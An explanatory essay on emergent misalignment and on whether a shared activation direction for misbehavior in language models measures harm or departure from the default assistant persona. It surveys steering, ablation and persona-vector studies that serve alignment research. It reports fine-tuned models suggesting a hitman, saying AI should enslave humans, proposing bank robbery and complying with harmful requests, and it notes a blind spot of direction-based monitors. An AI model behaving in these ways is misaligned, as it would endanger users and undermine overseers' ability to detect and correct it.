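# Departure from the default assistant persona as an explanation of a shared misbehavior direction in language models

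## How characters and traits are read as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find activation directions, which are lines in the space of those numbers along which some property of the output varies, such as how readily the model refuses a request or flatters a user. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported directions along which many kinds of undesirable behavior increase together. One proposed explanation is that these directions measure departure from the model's usual assistant character. This explanation draws on how developers build chat models, a few operations from linear algebra, and an experiment in which training on bad code had effects far outside coding.

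### Many characters, one assistant

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a chat model, developers train the network to predict the next token in books, articles, code and forum threads. These texts have many authors and speakers, and good prediction depends on who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, for instance by having David write a lukewarm reference, the model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

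A base model is a network that has only been pretrained. It can serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and lets the model predict the assistant's lines. Developers then use post-training to adjust the network so that it produces the lines they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, and training against a written specification. The resulting model plays a helpful, honest and harmless character, called the default assistant persona, unless asked to play another.

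After post-training, a language model can still simulate characters other than the assistant. A user or developer can instruct a chat model to answer as a pirate or a ghost, and it usually will. Other characters can also appear without being requested. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips, a common goal of rogue machines in fiction. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, and infer that the model learned it from stories about AI. They also point out that tools researchers train to read a base model's activations typically still work on the post-trained version, as one would expect if post-training mainly selects and refines a character the network could already simulate.

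Marks and colleagues present this as a useful mental model and leave open how much of an assistant's behavior it covers. They also acknowledge that the evidence may be biased. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly the old ones. Lu and colleagues measured activations and reached a compatible conclusion, that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

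### Activations and contrast vectors

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a sequence of layers. At each layer, every token position has an activation *h*, which is a list of *d* numbers. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make workplace assistants follow company values, describes *h* as the running representation from which the model chooses its next token, so editing *h* changes what the model writes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model with 48 layers and *d* = 5,120. Each *h* in that model is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

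The standard way to find the direction for a trait is to build a contrast vector:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

To find a direction for a trait, researchers average the model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that do not. The result points from answers without the trait toward answers with it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces the method from an early version that subtracted the activations for a single pair of prompts to the now common version that averages over many pairs. Averaging helps because any two prompts differ in topic, length and wording as well as in the trait, and over many pairs the accidental differences tend to cancel.

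Differences that recur in every pair do not cancel, however, which complicates any claim about what a direction means. Mittal and colleagues first built a contrast vector for each of many workplace values, such as integrity and accountability, from answers that upheld or violated all the values at stake in a scenario. The vectors were almost identical. They had captured a general signal for complying versus violating, so each vector's label described only part of its content. When they built pairs that differed mainly in one value, the vectors overlapped much less but were still not independent.

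Nadaf had the model generate one answer, then fed that text back through it twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations can only come from the description.

### Comparing, adding and deleting directions

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

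cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two directions point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions often point in roughly similar ways in three-dimensional space, but almost never do in thousands of dimensions. For spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the cosine of two random directions an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.016 to 0.020. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance, even though most of each direction is not shared with the other.

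Chance is a low bar, and a high cosine does not show that a direction influences behavior. In one model in the same study, Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of prompts had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64, yet adding them to the activations had no effect on the behavior under study. Researchers therefore also intervene. Steering adds a multiple *a* of the direction while the model writes:

h ← h + a·v

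This pushes the model toward the trait, or away from it if *a* is negative, and leaves the network's weights alone. The opposite kind of intervention, projecting out, deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. For a v of length 1:

h ← h − (h·v)v

h·v is the activation's projection, its position along the line, and the formula sets it to zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both operations to refusal, adding the refusal direction to induce refusals and projecting it out to suppress them. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to delete a subspace, a small set of directions removed together.

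For example, in two dimensions, let h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The projection of h on v is 3, and the cosine between them is 3/5 = 0.6. Steering h with a = 2 gives (5, 4). Projecting v out of h removes only the component along v and gives (0, 4).

Steering can show that a push along the direction is enough to produce a behavior, and projecting the direction out can show whether the behavior depends on it. Both need a control, usually the same operation with a random direction, because any large enough disturbance degrades a model. Strong steering in particular produces rambling or broken text, so OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used the highest steering strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. Its plain-language companion, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025),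 acknowledges that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that training makes.

### Finding directions without choosing a trait

A contrast vector requires someone to name the trait first. Principal component analysis starts from a collection of vectors x₁, …, xₙ, for example one mean activation for each of several hundred characters, and finds the directions along which they differ most. The first component is the unit vector w that maximizes the spread of the collection's projections:

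w₁ = the unit vector w with the largest value of mean[((xᵢ − x̄)·w)²]

Here x̄ is the average of all the vectors, and w₁ is the direction along which they vary most. The second component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The procedure doesn't name the components, so Lu and colleagues interpreted each one by hand from the characters at its two ends. They then defined their Assistant Axis as a contrast vector between the default assistant and the average of many played characters. A different choice of characters could change the components, even for the same model.

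A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The one that Wang and colleagues built for OpenAI's GPT-4o has 2.1 million directions. Each direction is called a sparse-autoencoder latent and ideally has a single meaning, which researchers infer from the texts on which it is most active.

### Emergent misalignment

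Most of the research on shared misbehavior grew out of one surprising result, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made public in February 2025 and describe more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small specialized dataset. The dataset held 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, a user wants a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets everyone read and edit the copy. No answer mentioned the flaw.

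The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It proposed hiring a hitman in response to an ordinary complaint about a husband, and when a user asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

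The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf reports that in the original experiments, the rate was 6% on 48 other questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were therefore still acceptable, but unacceptable answers had been almost absent before fine-tuning. The rate also varied by model, reaching about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed hardly any effect.

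Three comparison models, trained to narrow down the cause, did not develop similar broad misbehavior. One was trained on secure code, another on data that taught it to stop refusing harmful requests (a form of jailbreaking), and the third on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests but did not volunteer malicious answers, whereas the original insecure-code model typically still refused explicitly harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

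The teaching control is the most important evidence because the code is the same in both cases and only the implied intention differs. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning, and not just the content of its answers, leads to the broad misbehavior, though they still regard the cause as an open question. Marks and colleagues describe this in terms of characters. Someone who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program is probably not a competent, ethical helper, so training on such answers shifts the model toward characters who would behave that way. Someone who supplies flawed code for a class, by contrast, is just following instructions.

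The control has not given the expected result in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The datasets differed in the expected direction only on a finer measure, how strongly the first training step favored misaligned answers over aligned ones, and the gap was small. The influence of intent is therefore well supported in GPT-4o but much weaker in this smaller model.

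Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other fields, and each dataset produced more misalignment than insecure code had. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had never been through post-training. Because that model answered everything with code after fine-tuning, they had to embed their questions in a programming task, and they warn that bad code is hard to distinguish from bad character in that setting. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is merely a side effect of post-training.

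### How researchers score the answers

Percentages like these come from a second language model that judges the answers. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reproduces the judge's instructions. GPT-4o reads each question and answer, then gives the answer separate ratings from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Betley and colleagues discard answers with coherence below 50 and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 on alignment. The coherence rating ignores morality, so a fluent and cruel answer can score 100. Without the coherence filter, a model that fine-tuning or steering had damaged could seem misaligned when it was only producing nonsense.

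Misalignment rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter judge, which counted malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not a mere wish for more power. Nadaf kept the thresholds of Betley and colleagues but used a different judge model and found that its alignment scores clustered on about ten values, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

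The scale is also limited in every experiment with characters because it measures the harm in an answer but not who appears to be speaking. A careless assistant who gives dangerous medical advice in a professional tone can receive the same score as a theatrical villain who gives the same advice, although the assistant has stayed much closer to the default assistant persona.

Researchers have found activation directions inside language models that many forms of misbehavior seem to share. One interpretation is that such a direction measures how malicious or benign the model's character is. Another is that it mainly measures how far the model has moved from the default assistant persona. It is still unclear which interpretation fits the evidence better.

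## Evidence that different misbehaviors share one direction

Both interpretations assume that different misbehaviors share one direction. Some researchers test this by building vectors for several bad traits in a single model and comparing them. Others fine-tune copies of one model on different harmful datasets and check whether the copies change in the same way. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice change in much the same way, but models trained on bad code can change quite differently.

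### Vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used method for single traits in *Persona Vectors*. They applied it to evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination (making things up). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the same procedure for sycophancy and hallucination. The procedure starts with pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other encourages the model to be helpful. The model answers a set of questions under both prompts. Another model judges whether each answer is coherent and shows the trait, and researchers use these judgments to filter the answers. The persona vector for each layer is the contrast vector between the two remaining sets of answers.

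According to Nadaf, a trait's persona vector predicts how fine-tuning will change that trait, and steering with the vector can strengthen or weaken the trait. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that negative traits tend to shift together.

The method could itself produce some of this overlap, because every trait has the same opposite. In the prompts that *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists for all three traits, one side opens by calling the model an evil, sycophancy or hallucination assistant, and the other always opens with "You are a helpful assistant." Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean activations for two bad traits and m₀ the mean for the helpful answers. The persona vectors are m₁ − m₀ and m₂ − m₀. Suppose the three means are all at right angles, so that the two traits have nothing in common, and that m₁ and m₂ have length 1 while m₀ has length r. Then:

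cos(m₁ − m₀, m₂ − m₀) = r² / (1 + r²)

The cosine is 0.5 when r = 1 and 0.8 when r = 2, even though the traits are unrelated. Real activations don't fit this calculation exactly, and the rest of the helpful prompt varies from trait to trait. Still, part of any overlap between two persona vectors may exist only because both point away from the helpful assistant.

Training for one trait can change behavior outside that trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied Chen and colleagues' extraction procedure unchanged to three open models and fine-tuned each model separately on examples of sycophancy and of hallucination. They then measured how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 8% of the requests after sycophancy training and 61% after hallucination training. The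 figures were 20% and 72% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 48% and 91% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Tang and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights, then removes the vector afterwards. At the highest strength, the hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests to 22%, 4.4% and 6.3% in the three models, although their hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. The sycophancy vector had small effects, which were good on some safety benchmarks and bad on others. The hallucination vector therefore seems closely linked to refusal, and the sycophancy vector much less so. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the link may not involve bad character, because a model that learns to answer every question, even when it does not know the answer, may also learn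 to answer the ones it should refuse.

Another way to look for common content is to break the vectors into smaller parts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. No feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any persona vector, so each vector is a mixture of features. The evil vector aligned with features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten closest to the evil vector and also among the ten closest to the hallucination vector. This may be a general role-play feature, in which case the two vectors partly share a theatrical style.

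Even a single trait may not have a single direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the vectors for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B-IT but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, steering with the opinion vector changed the rate of sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, but steering either kind of sycophancy with the other's vector changed its rate by only 11 to 19 points.

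### Models misaligned on different kinds of advice

The most cited evidence for a common direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each model, they built a contrast vector between its misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf reports that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. At a cosine of 0.8, one direction accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the other's squared length, so the directions are very similar but not identical.

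Soligo and colleagues also deleted the directions. One of their models gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Projecting out its direction at a single layer reduced this to 4%, and doing so with the same vector at every layer reduced it to 0.25%. They then deleted this vector from two models trained on other data, which removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because it shows that a direction taken from one model affects how another behaves.

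Soligo and colleagues point out that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. Their models were all fine-tuned from the same original model, so the results show that different training data can push one network in a similar direction, but not whether unrelated networks develop the same structure. Nadaf used another method to measure the shared part of the shifts in three such models and obtained 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

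The similarity may extend to the attention heads, the components that move information from one token position to another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of the same three kinds of advice. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activations toward the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three rankings. If the rankings were independent random orders, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001.

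Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the operation and replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

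The top heads matter, but they account for less than half of the misalignment in the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between models and measured how strongly each model preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones. The swapped heads reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. However, the generation and swapping tests used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same medical-model answers, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

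Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, extended the comparison to more topics by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets. For each resulting model, they computed a harm direction, the contrast vector between its harmful and harmless answers. The directions from the models trained on financial, sports and medical advice had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. The legal and security directions had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical direction. The common direction therefore extends beyond the three datasets that Soligo and colleagues used.

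### Where the similarity breaks down

The evidence for a common direction is weaker for models trained on data in other formats. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison of Soligo and colleagues with models trained on insecure code. They also rewrote some datasets to change their format while keeping the content. For example, an exchange in which the assistant wrongly tells a user that taking dietary supplements rules out donating blood became a coding task with the same error. Another dataset contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is odd but harmless. Li and colleagues found the following average cosines across layers:

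| Original model | Datasets compared | Same format? | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and financial advice | Yes | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | No | +0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | No | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Yes (chat) | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | No | +0.46 |
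| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | No | −0.12 |

The Qwen results separate the effects of format and content most clearly. The bad medical advice shares its harmful content with its coded version, but its direction is much closer to the direction from harmless opinions about music, which have a similar format. In these comparisons, a similar format mattered more than similarly harmful content. The code versions also produced less misalignment than the advice or chat versions in every model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested, by 52.5% on average.

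Without any deletion, 4.48% of answers from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice were both misaligned and coherent. Deleting the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but deleting the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A direction from one misaligned model therefore does not always reduce misalignment in another.

It is hard to explain why misalignment more than tripled. If two directions are nearly at right angles, deleting one should leave the other almost unchanged, so the expected effect was close to zero. The insecure-code direction may overlap with activity that helps the medical model answer well, or the deletion may have disturbed the model more generally. Deleting a random direction would help distinguish these possibilities, but Li and colleagues do not report that control for this experiment.

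The low cosines may also be partly due to how the directions are measured. Like any contrast vector, a misalignment direction can pick up other consistent differences between the two sets of answers used to compute it. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may contain differences in content or style. Code-trained models may write in a different style when they misbehave, which would change the direction even if part of the underlying cause were the same.

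Suppose two directions share a component s but each also has a part of its own, a in one and b in the other, with everything at right angles and the separate parts three times as long as s. Then:

cos(s + a, s + b) = |s|² / (|s|² + 9|s|²) = 0.1

Two directions with a cosine similarity near zero are mostly different, but they may still have something in common.

Some studies that look for a common component have found one in code-trained models too. Wang and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder latent that was active in every misaligned model they examined, and Nadaf found overlapping subspaces for reckless speakers in four domains, including code. Weckauff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless answers using one model's activations, then tested them on the other models. The classifiers did better than chance for all 30 pairings of the six models, one of which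 was trained on insecure code. This is a weaker test than comparing whole directions, since a classifier can succeed by detecting a subject that often occurs in harmful answers.

### Misbehavior and similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues explain their results by how similar a prompt is to the training data. They measure this as a distance in the activations of the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. This has nothing to do with distance from the default assistant persona. They average the activations for all the training prompts to get a center c. For a test prompt with activation h, the distance is:

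distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

Li and colleagues selected 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations between people and chat models, that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. GPT-5.4 rated the fine-tuned models' answers for evil from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues then sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared distance with each group's average evil score. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance increased. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern appeared with the harmful training.

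The relationship for a single prompt is probably weaker than the reported correlation. Averaging groups of prompts removes much of the random variation, and Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation, although they found the same pattern in many layers. The judge's scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers. Open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the advice datasets and leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain part of the correlation for those datasets. It does not explain the insecure-code results, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

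*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides partial support. Activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The original model's activations therefore contain information about where misalignment will appear, but the same model's scores on the same questions still vary with the fine-tuning dataset.

Li and colleagues use the distance pattern to argue that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models given a system prompt to be evil, this time on 2,000 prompts not selected for evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the original models with the evil system prompt, and +0.43 for the original models when they were instead shown eight examples of evil answers.

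The correlations behind these averages differ greatly between models. For the evil system prompt, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B-IT but −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as the −0.65 for the fine-tuned Olmo model. The comparison also has a flaw, since the prompted models never trained on insecure code and there is little reason to expect their behavior to depend on how closely a prompt resembles it. The result does show that fine-tuned models misbehave unevenly, which rules out a complete switch to a character that is equally evil everywhere. The same results would fit a partial shift toward an evil character, with a larger shift on prompts similar to the training data.

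Fine-tuning might push activations along the same direction for every prompt, but push harder for prompts near the training data. This would produce the correlation with distance, so that correlation alone does not rule out a common direction. Li and colleagues show, however, that some pairs of datasets do not share one.

Distance also fails to explain the effects of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight test questions or added random tokens to the end of them, and found large differences in how evil the answers were. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A misalignment direction found by the method of Soligo and colleagues did better in some cases, but its correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.69.

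They then fitted a new direction w for each fine-tuned model by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients:

w = the vector that minimizes mean[(x̃ᵢ·w − yᵢ)²] + α|w|²

Here x̃ᵢ is the original model's activation for prompt i minus the center of the training data, yᵢ is the evil score of the fine-tuned model's answer, and α controls the penalty on large coefficients. Projections onto this direction correlated with evil scores at +0.33 to +0.75 in all six tests. A linear direction can therefore predict misbehavior, but the direction that did so reliably was specific to the model and its training data.

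In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found even less overlap in a different kind of experiment. They fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in context but would be harmful elsewhere. One dataset covered animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal, and the test questions were about equality between people. Misaligned answers to these questions rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Two other datasets caused similar problems with privacy and physical safety.

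Bakman and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction for each of the three subjects. Steering with these directions produced misaligned answers more often than steering with a random vector. The three directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and the researchers conclude that there is no single "evilness" vector across these datasets.

The training data was harmless and the misbehavior mostly stayed within the subject each dataset targeted, so this is not a direct test of the result from Soligo and colleagues. None of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The results suggest that a model can learn separate bad habits without moving along a common direction, and that these habits tend not to spread.

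Bakman and colleagues give an explanation similar to Li and colleagues'. They say their training and test questions had similar structures and activations in the original model, so fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. When they subtracted part of the average test-question activation during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings, and the models still learned most of the training task. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the correlation with distance.

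### What a shared direction can mean

When researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different harmful datasets that are all written as advice or ordinary chat, the copies usually change in similar directions. Deleting one copy's direction from another copy can also remove much of the second copy's misbehavior. Soligo and colleagues showed both effects in copies of one model, and Li and colleagues also found high cosine similarities between the directions in Qwen and Olmo models.

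The claim that misbehaviors share one direction does not extend to all misbehavior or all models. Directions from different original models cannot be compared directly by cosine, because each network has its own coordinates. Within a single model, the direction from insecure code can be almost unrelated to the one from bad advice. This may be because the format changes the misbehavior itself, the style in which the model expresses it, or both, and the existing cosines are not enough to tell which.

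Models that share a direction can still behave differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the direction for harmful answers was almost at right angles to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned. A model can therefore become more harmful without describing itself as more misaligned.

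Comparing models trained on different kinds of bad code would clarify the role of format, because every cosine that Li and colleagues list includes at least one model trained on advice. If the code-trained models had similar directions, there would be at least two common directions, one for each format. If they did not, the similarity among advice-trained models would be more of a special case.

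## Two readings of the direction and where their predictions differ

Fine-tuning copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice moves them in similar directions, but this does not show what the shared direction measures. Many researchers describe it as measuring the model's character. In lecture slides, Soligo (2025) labels it an "evil vector", and OpenAI writes of "misaligned persona" features and a "bad boy persona". *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) explains emergent misalignment as a model lastingly acquiring a malicious character. In *Where is the Mind*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the helpful assistant and an "evil" persona as two privileged characters.

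In a lay summary of their work, Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation for a model's unsettling behavior. They ask whether the assistant "has wandered off stage" and some other character has taken its place. That character might be cruel, but it might also be kind or merely odd.

The two readings predict different results from suppressing the direction. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a blog post about steering vectors optimized on a single example, argues that a single representation of "general misalignment" would be very good news, because developers could suppress it without foreseeing every form of bad behavior. If the direction mostly measures distance from the assistant, suppressing it would pull the model back toward its usual character, but it would also suppress harmless role-play and could miss harmful answers written in the assistant's usual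 manner.

### Two claims that could each be false

Two coordinates make the disagreement precise. Give every character that a model can play a departure score, which is its distance from the default assistant persona, and a harm score, which is negative for characters kinder than the assistant. A character's position s on the misbehavior direction is then roughly:

s = α·departure + β·harm

Under the good-versus-bad reading, α is close to zero, so position depends almost entirely on harm. Equally harmful characters should have the same position however much they resemble the assistant, and saintly characters should be at the opposite end from cruel ones. A kind but outlandish character positioned close to the villains would count against this reading.

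Under the distance reading, α is the larger coefficient, so position depends mostly on departure. A gentle ghost and a murderous ghost should have similar positions, and a harmful answer in the assistant's ordinary manner should be close to the default. A wide gap between the ghosts or a high position for the harmful answer would count against this reading.

Neither reading has to be entirely right. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, departure accounts for 64% of the direction's squared length (0.8²) and harm for the other 36%. Both readings are about what the direction measures, not what makes an answer harmful. Even if the direction measured only distance from the default persona, two characters at the same distance could behave very differently.

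### A worked example

Suppose a model's characters differ only in departure from the default assistant and in harm, and these two axes are at right angles. In (departure, harm) coordinates, the default assistant is at (0, 0). A theatrical but harmless bard is at (4, 0), an angel at (4, −3), and a demon at (4, 3). A careless adviser, who gives dangerous advice in the assistant's calm professional manner, is at (0, 3).

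A researcher looking for an "evil" direction might subtract the default assistant's activations from the demon's. The result is (4, 3), which has length 5, so its cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 with the departure axis and 3/5 = 0.6 with the harm axis. The vector points more toward departure from the assistant than toward harm, although the researcher chose the demon for its cruelty. Steering the default assistant along the whole vector would produce the demon, so the researcher would have good reason to think the "evil" label was correct.

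Subtracting the angel from the demon gives (0, 6) instead, a difference only in harm, because the two are equally far from the assistant and departure cancels. Subtracting the default from the bard gives (4, 0), a difference only in departure.

The third column below gives each character's position on the demon-minus-default direction. The last two columns give what those positions would be if the direction measured only departure or only harm, scaled so that the demon is always at 5.

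| Character | Departure, harm | Position on demon minus default | If only departure counted | If only harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bard | (4, 0) | 3.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Angel | (4, −3) | 1.4 | 5 | −5 |
| Demon | (4, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Careless adviser | (0, 3) | 1.8 | 0 | 5 |

Measurements of the default assistant and the demon alone cannot distinguish the two readings. The demon's position gives one equation, 4α + 3β = 5, which holds for α = 1.25 and β = 0 but also for α = 0 and β = 5/3. The angel gives a second equation, 4α − 3β = 1.4, and the two together give α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Similarly, if every harmful character in a study of real models is also far from the assistant, no amount of data on those characters will show which property the direction measures.

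The mixture also matters for monitoring, because an alarm set to go off at positions above 2.5 would flag the bard and miss the careless adviser.

Several common experimental designs resemble subtracting the default persona from the demon persona. The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues are one example, because they contrast every trait with the helpful assistant. The directions of Soligo and colleagues may be another, since a fine-tuned model's aligned answers probably sound like the ordinary assistant. How much those directions reflect departure from the default then depends on whether the misaligned answers sound like a villain or like a careless professional.

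*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on evil characters caused stronger misalignment than fine-tuning on incorrect advice. This result also fits either reading, because answers in an evil voice are probably both more malicious and further from the assistant's manner.

Nadaf's contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker is closer to subtracting the angel from the demon. Even there, departure from the default assistant may not cancel completely, since a cautious speaker probably resembles that assistant more than a reckless one does.

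Measuring departure is also difficult because the Assistant Axis depends on which played characters the researchers average. In the example, the average of the bard, angel and demon is (4, 0), and the axis measures only departure. Without the angel, the average is (4, 1.5), and the axis has a cosine of 0.35 (ignoring sign) with harm. Real axes may also mix departure with harm. Lu and colleagues conclude from steering experiments that the assistant end of the axis encodes, at least in part, the default harmless persona.

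*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) builds an alternative assistant vector by contrasting the assistant with just five roles from the far end of the published Assistant Axis. This vector's cosine similarity with the published axis is 0.831, so about 31% of each vector's squared length is not shared with the other. Averaging only five roles may account for some of that difference, but using the published axis to choose the roles makes agreement more likely.

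### Why average harm can rise with distance

Researchers usually report harm as a rate, which cannot fall below zero, so a study would record the angel's harm score of −3 as 0, the same as the default assistant's. At a distance of 4, the average harm score of the angel, bard and demon is 0, but the average of the recorded values (0, 0 and 3) is 1 because the angel's score no longer offsets the demon's.

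The same thing happens with larger groups of characters. Suppose harm scores at some distance are spread evenly between −x and x. The average score is 0, but after replacing every negative score with 0, the average is:

mean of max(0, harm) = x/4

If characters become more varied with distance from the default assistant, x and average recorded harm both grow, even though the characters are no more likely to be cruel than kind.

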